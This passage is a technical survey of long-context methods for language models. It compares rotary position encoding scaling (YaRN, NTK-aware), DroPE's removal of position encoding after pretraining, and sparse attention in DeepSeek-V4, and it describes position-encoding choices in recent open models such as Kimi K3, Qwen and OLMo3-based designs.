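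*Beyond Real* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less radical design, which keeps all the rotations and adds a second set of attention scores, computed with each query rotated by a further quarter turn. Together, the two sets cover a pair's full range of values after half a turn instead of a whole one. In Llama 2's heads, this would reduce the number of pairs with unseen values from 18 to 14. The design beat ordinary RoPE on RULER and BABILong up to 64k, but only in models with fewer than 800 million parameters, and it wasn't tested on summarisation.

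### Dropping position encoding after pretraining

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) argues that scaled encodings prevent models from generalising to long texts. To keep the slow pairs within their trained angles, a method has to slow them by at least s. But heads that match tokens by content rely mostly on these pairs. Slowing the pairs changes the scores in those heads, most of all at long distances, where the model needs the scores to find information.

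When YaRN was tested without fine-tuning on inputs up to twice the training length, perplexity stayed low, but the model missed facts outside the most recent part of the text. It behaved much as if the input had been cut to the original window.

DroPE removes all of RoPE's rotations after pretraining, then trains the model for a while longer at its original context length. It keeps RoPE for most of pretraining because models without it learn more slowly. Once the rotations are removed, the model gets information about token order only from the causal mask. A 360-million-parameter model with a 2k-token window recovered over 95% of its performance on short tasks within 5 billion tokens of this further training.

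DroPE did best in a retrieval test at twice the training length. A model with half a billion parameters found 41.6% of facts among decoys, compared with 19.4% for NTK-aware scaling and 0.5% for YaRN. The team also tested summaries of government reports:

| Model | Unscaled | NTK-aware | YaRN | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 4.5 | 23.7 | 15.0 | 21.9 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 4.7 | 24.7 | 17.2 | 24.8 |
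| Llama 2 7B | 32.4 | 32.9 | 26.7 | 39.5 |

DroPE clearly outperforms NTK-aware scaling only on Llama 2. That comparison is uneven because the DroPE version had 20 billion tokens of additional training and the rescaled versions had none. Unscaled Llama 2 scored 32.4 despite its 4k window, so the task probably required little reading at distances near 64k tokens.

The argument against scaling goes too far, though it is plausible for a model that receives no further training. With dynamic YaRN and no retraining, the model that Hu and colleagues tested found 92% of single facts at four times its training length. A model that saw only the last quarter of the text would find about a quarter of them. The tested model had practised similar tasks in training, which may explain why it did so much better than Gelberg and colleagues' models. Fine-tuning can also repair the shifted scores, as Qwen1.5-7B's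 summaries at 128k suggest.

Removing the encoding may lead a model to learn position patterns that hold only within its training length. Hu and colleagues suspected this had happened in their sparse-attention model, which had no position encoding. Lévy and colleagues found that models pretrained without any encoding failed beyond their training length. Neither group tested DroPE's method, which trains with RoPE first and removes it later.

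### Sparse attention with a fixed budget

Sparse attention limits dilution, but DeepSeek adopted it mainly to save computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much key-value memory as DeepSeek-V3.2.

V4 has two main types of attention layer. One compresses small groups of tokens into single entries, scores the entries with a lightweight selector and attends only to the highest-scoring ones. The other compresses the text much more heavily and attends to every entry. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, the smaller model, has 21 layers of the first type, where the selector picks 512 entries, and 20 of the second, where each entry stands for 128 tokens. The heavily compressed layers therefore reduce a 128k input to 1,024 entries and a million tokens to about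 8,000, no more than the number of tokens in an ordinary 8k text.

Both types also let each token attend to its most recent neighbours without compression. Each head has a learned sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator that lets the head give every token almost no weight, so it doesn't depend on the first token to absorb unused attention.

A selector with a fixed budget can still pick the wrong entries, as NSA's failure at 64k showed, and heavy compression may lose details. The best evidence from a task close to summarisation comes from *LongNovel*, where V4-Flash judged summaries as accurately at 100k tokens as at 64k, but no comparison separates the effect of sparse attention from that of V4's training.

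### What current open models do

Recent open models rely less on rescaling after pretraining than the models of 2023 did, and Kimi K3, from July 2026, avoids it altogether. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a window of a million tokens and no explicit position encoding. Information about token order comes from Kimi Delta Attention layers, which carry a running memory through the text and let old content fade. Li notes that its developers could therefore continue training up to a million tokens without rescaling any rotations. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of without position encoding in any layer. He writes that recent models more commonly use RoPE in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and no position encoding in layers that attend to the whole text.

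DeepSeek and GLM-5 rotate only some of the coordinates. DeepSeek V4, for example, applies RoPE to the last 64 coordinates of each query and key-value entry. *ArchSpace* gives an indication of Qwen's recent practice because it includes small models based on the Qwen3.5 design. These models rotate a quarter of the coordinates and use a base of 10 million from the start of pretraining. They keep that base, without any rescaling, when the training length rises from 8k to 64k. The design of the newer Qwen3.8-Max is not public.

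YaRN also remains in use. The OLMo3-based models in *ArchSpace* apply it with s = 8 to extend their context from 8k to 64k tokens, but only in the full-attention layers. The other layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens, so the token distances they handle don't grow with the context, and they keep the original rotations. Li cautions against crediting a model's stated context window to its position encoding alone, since training length and other design choices also affect how the model behaves.
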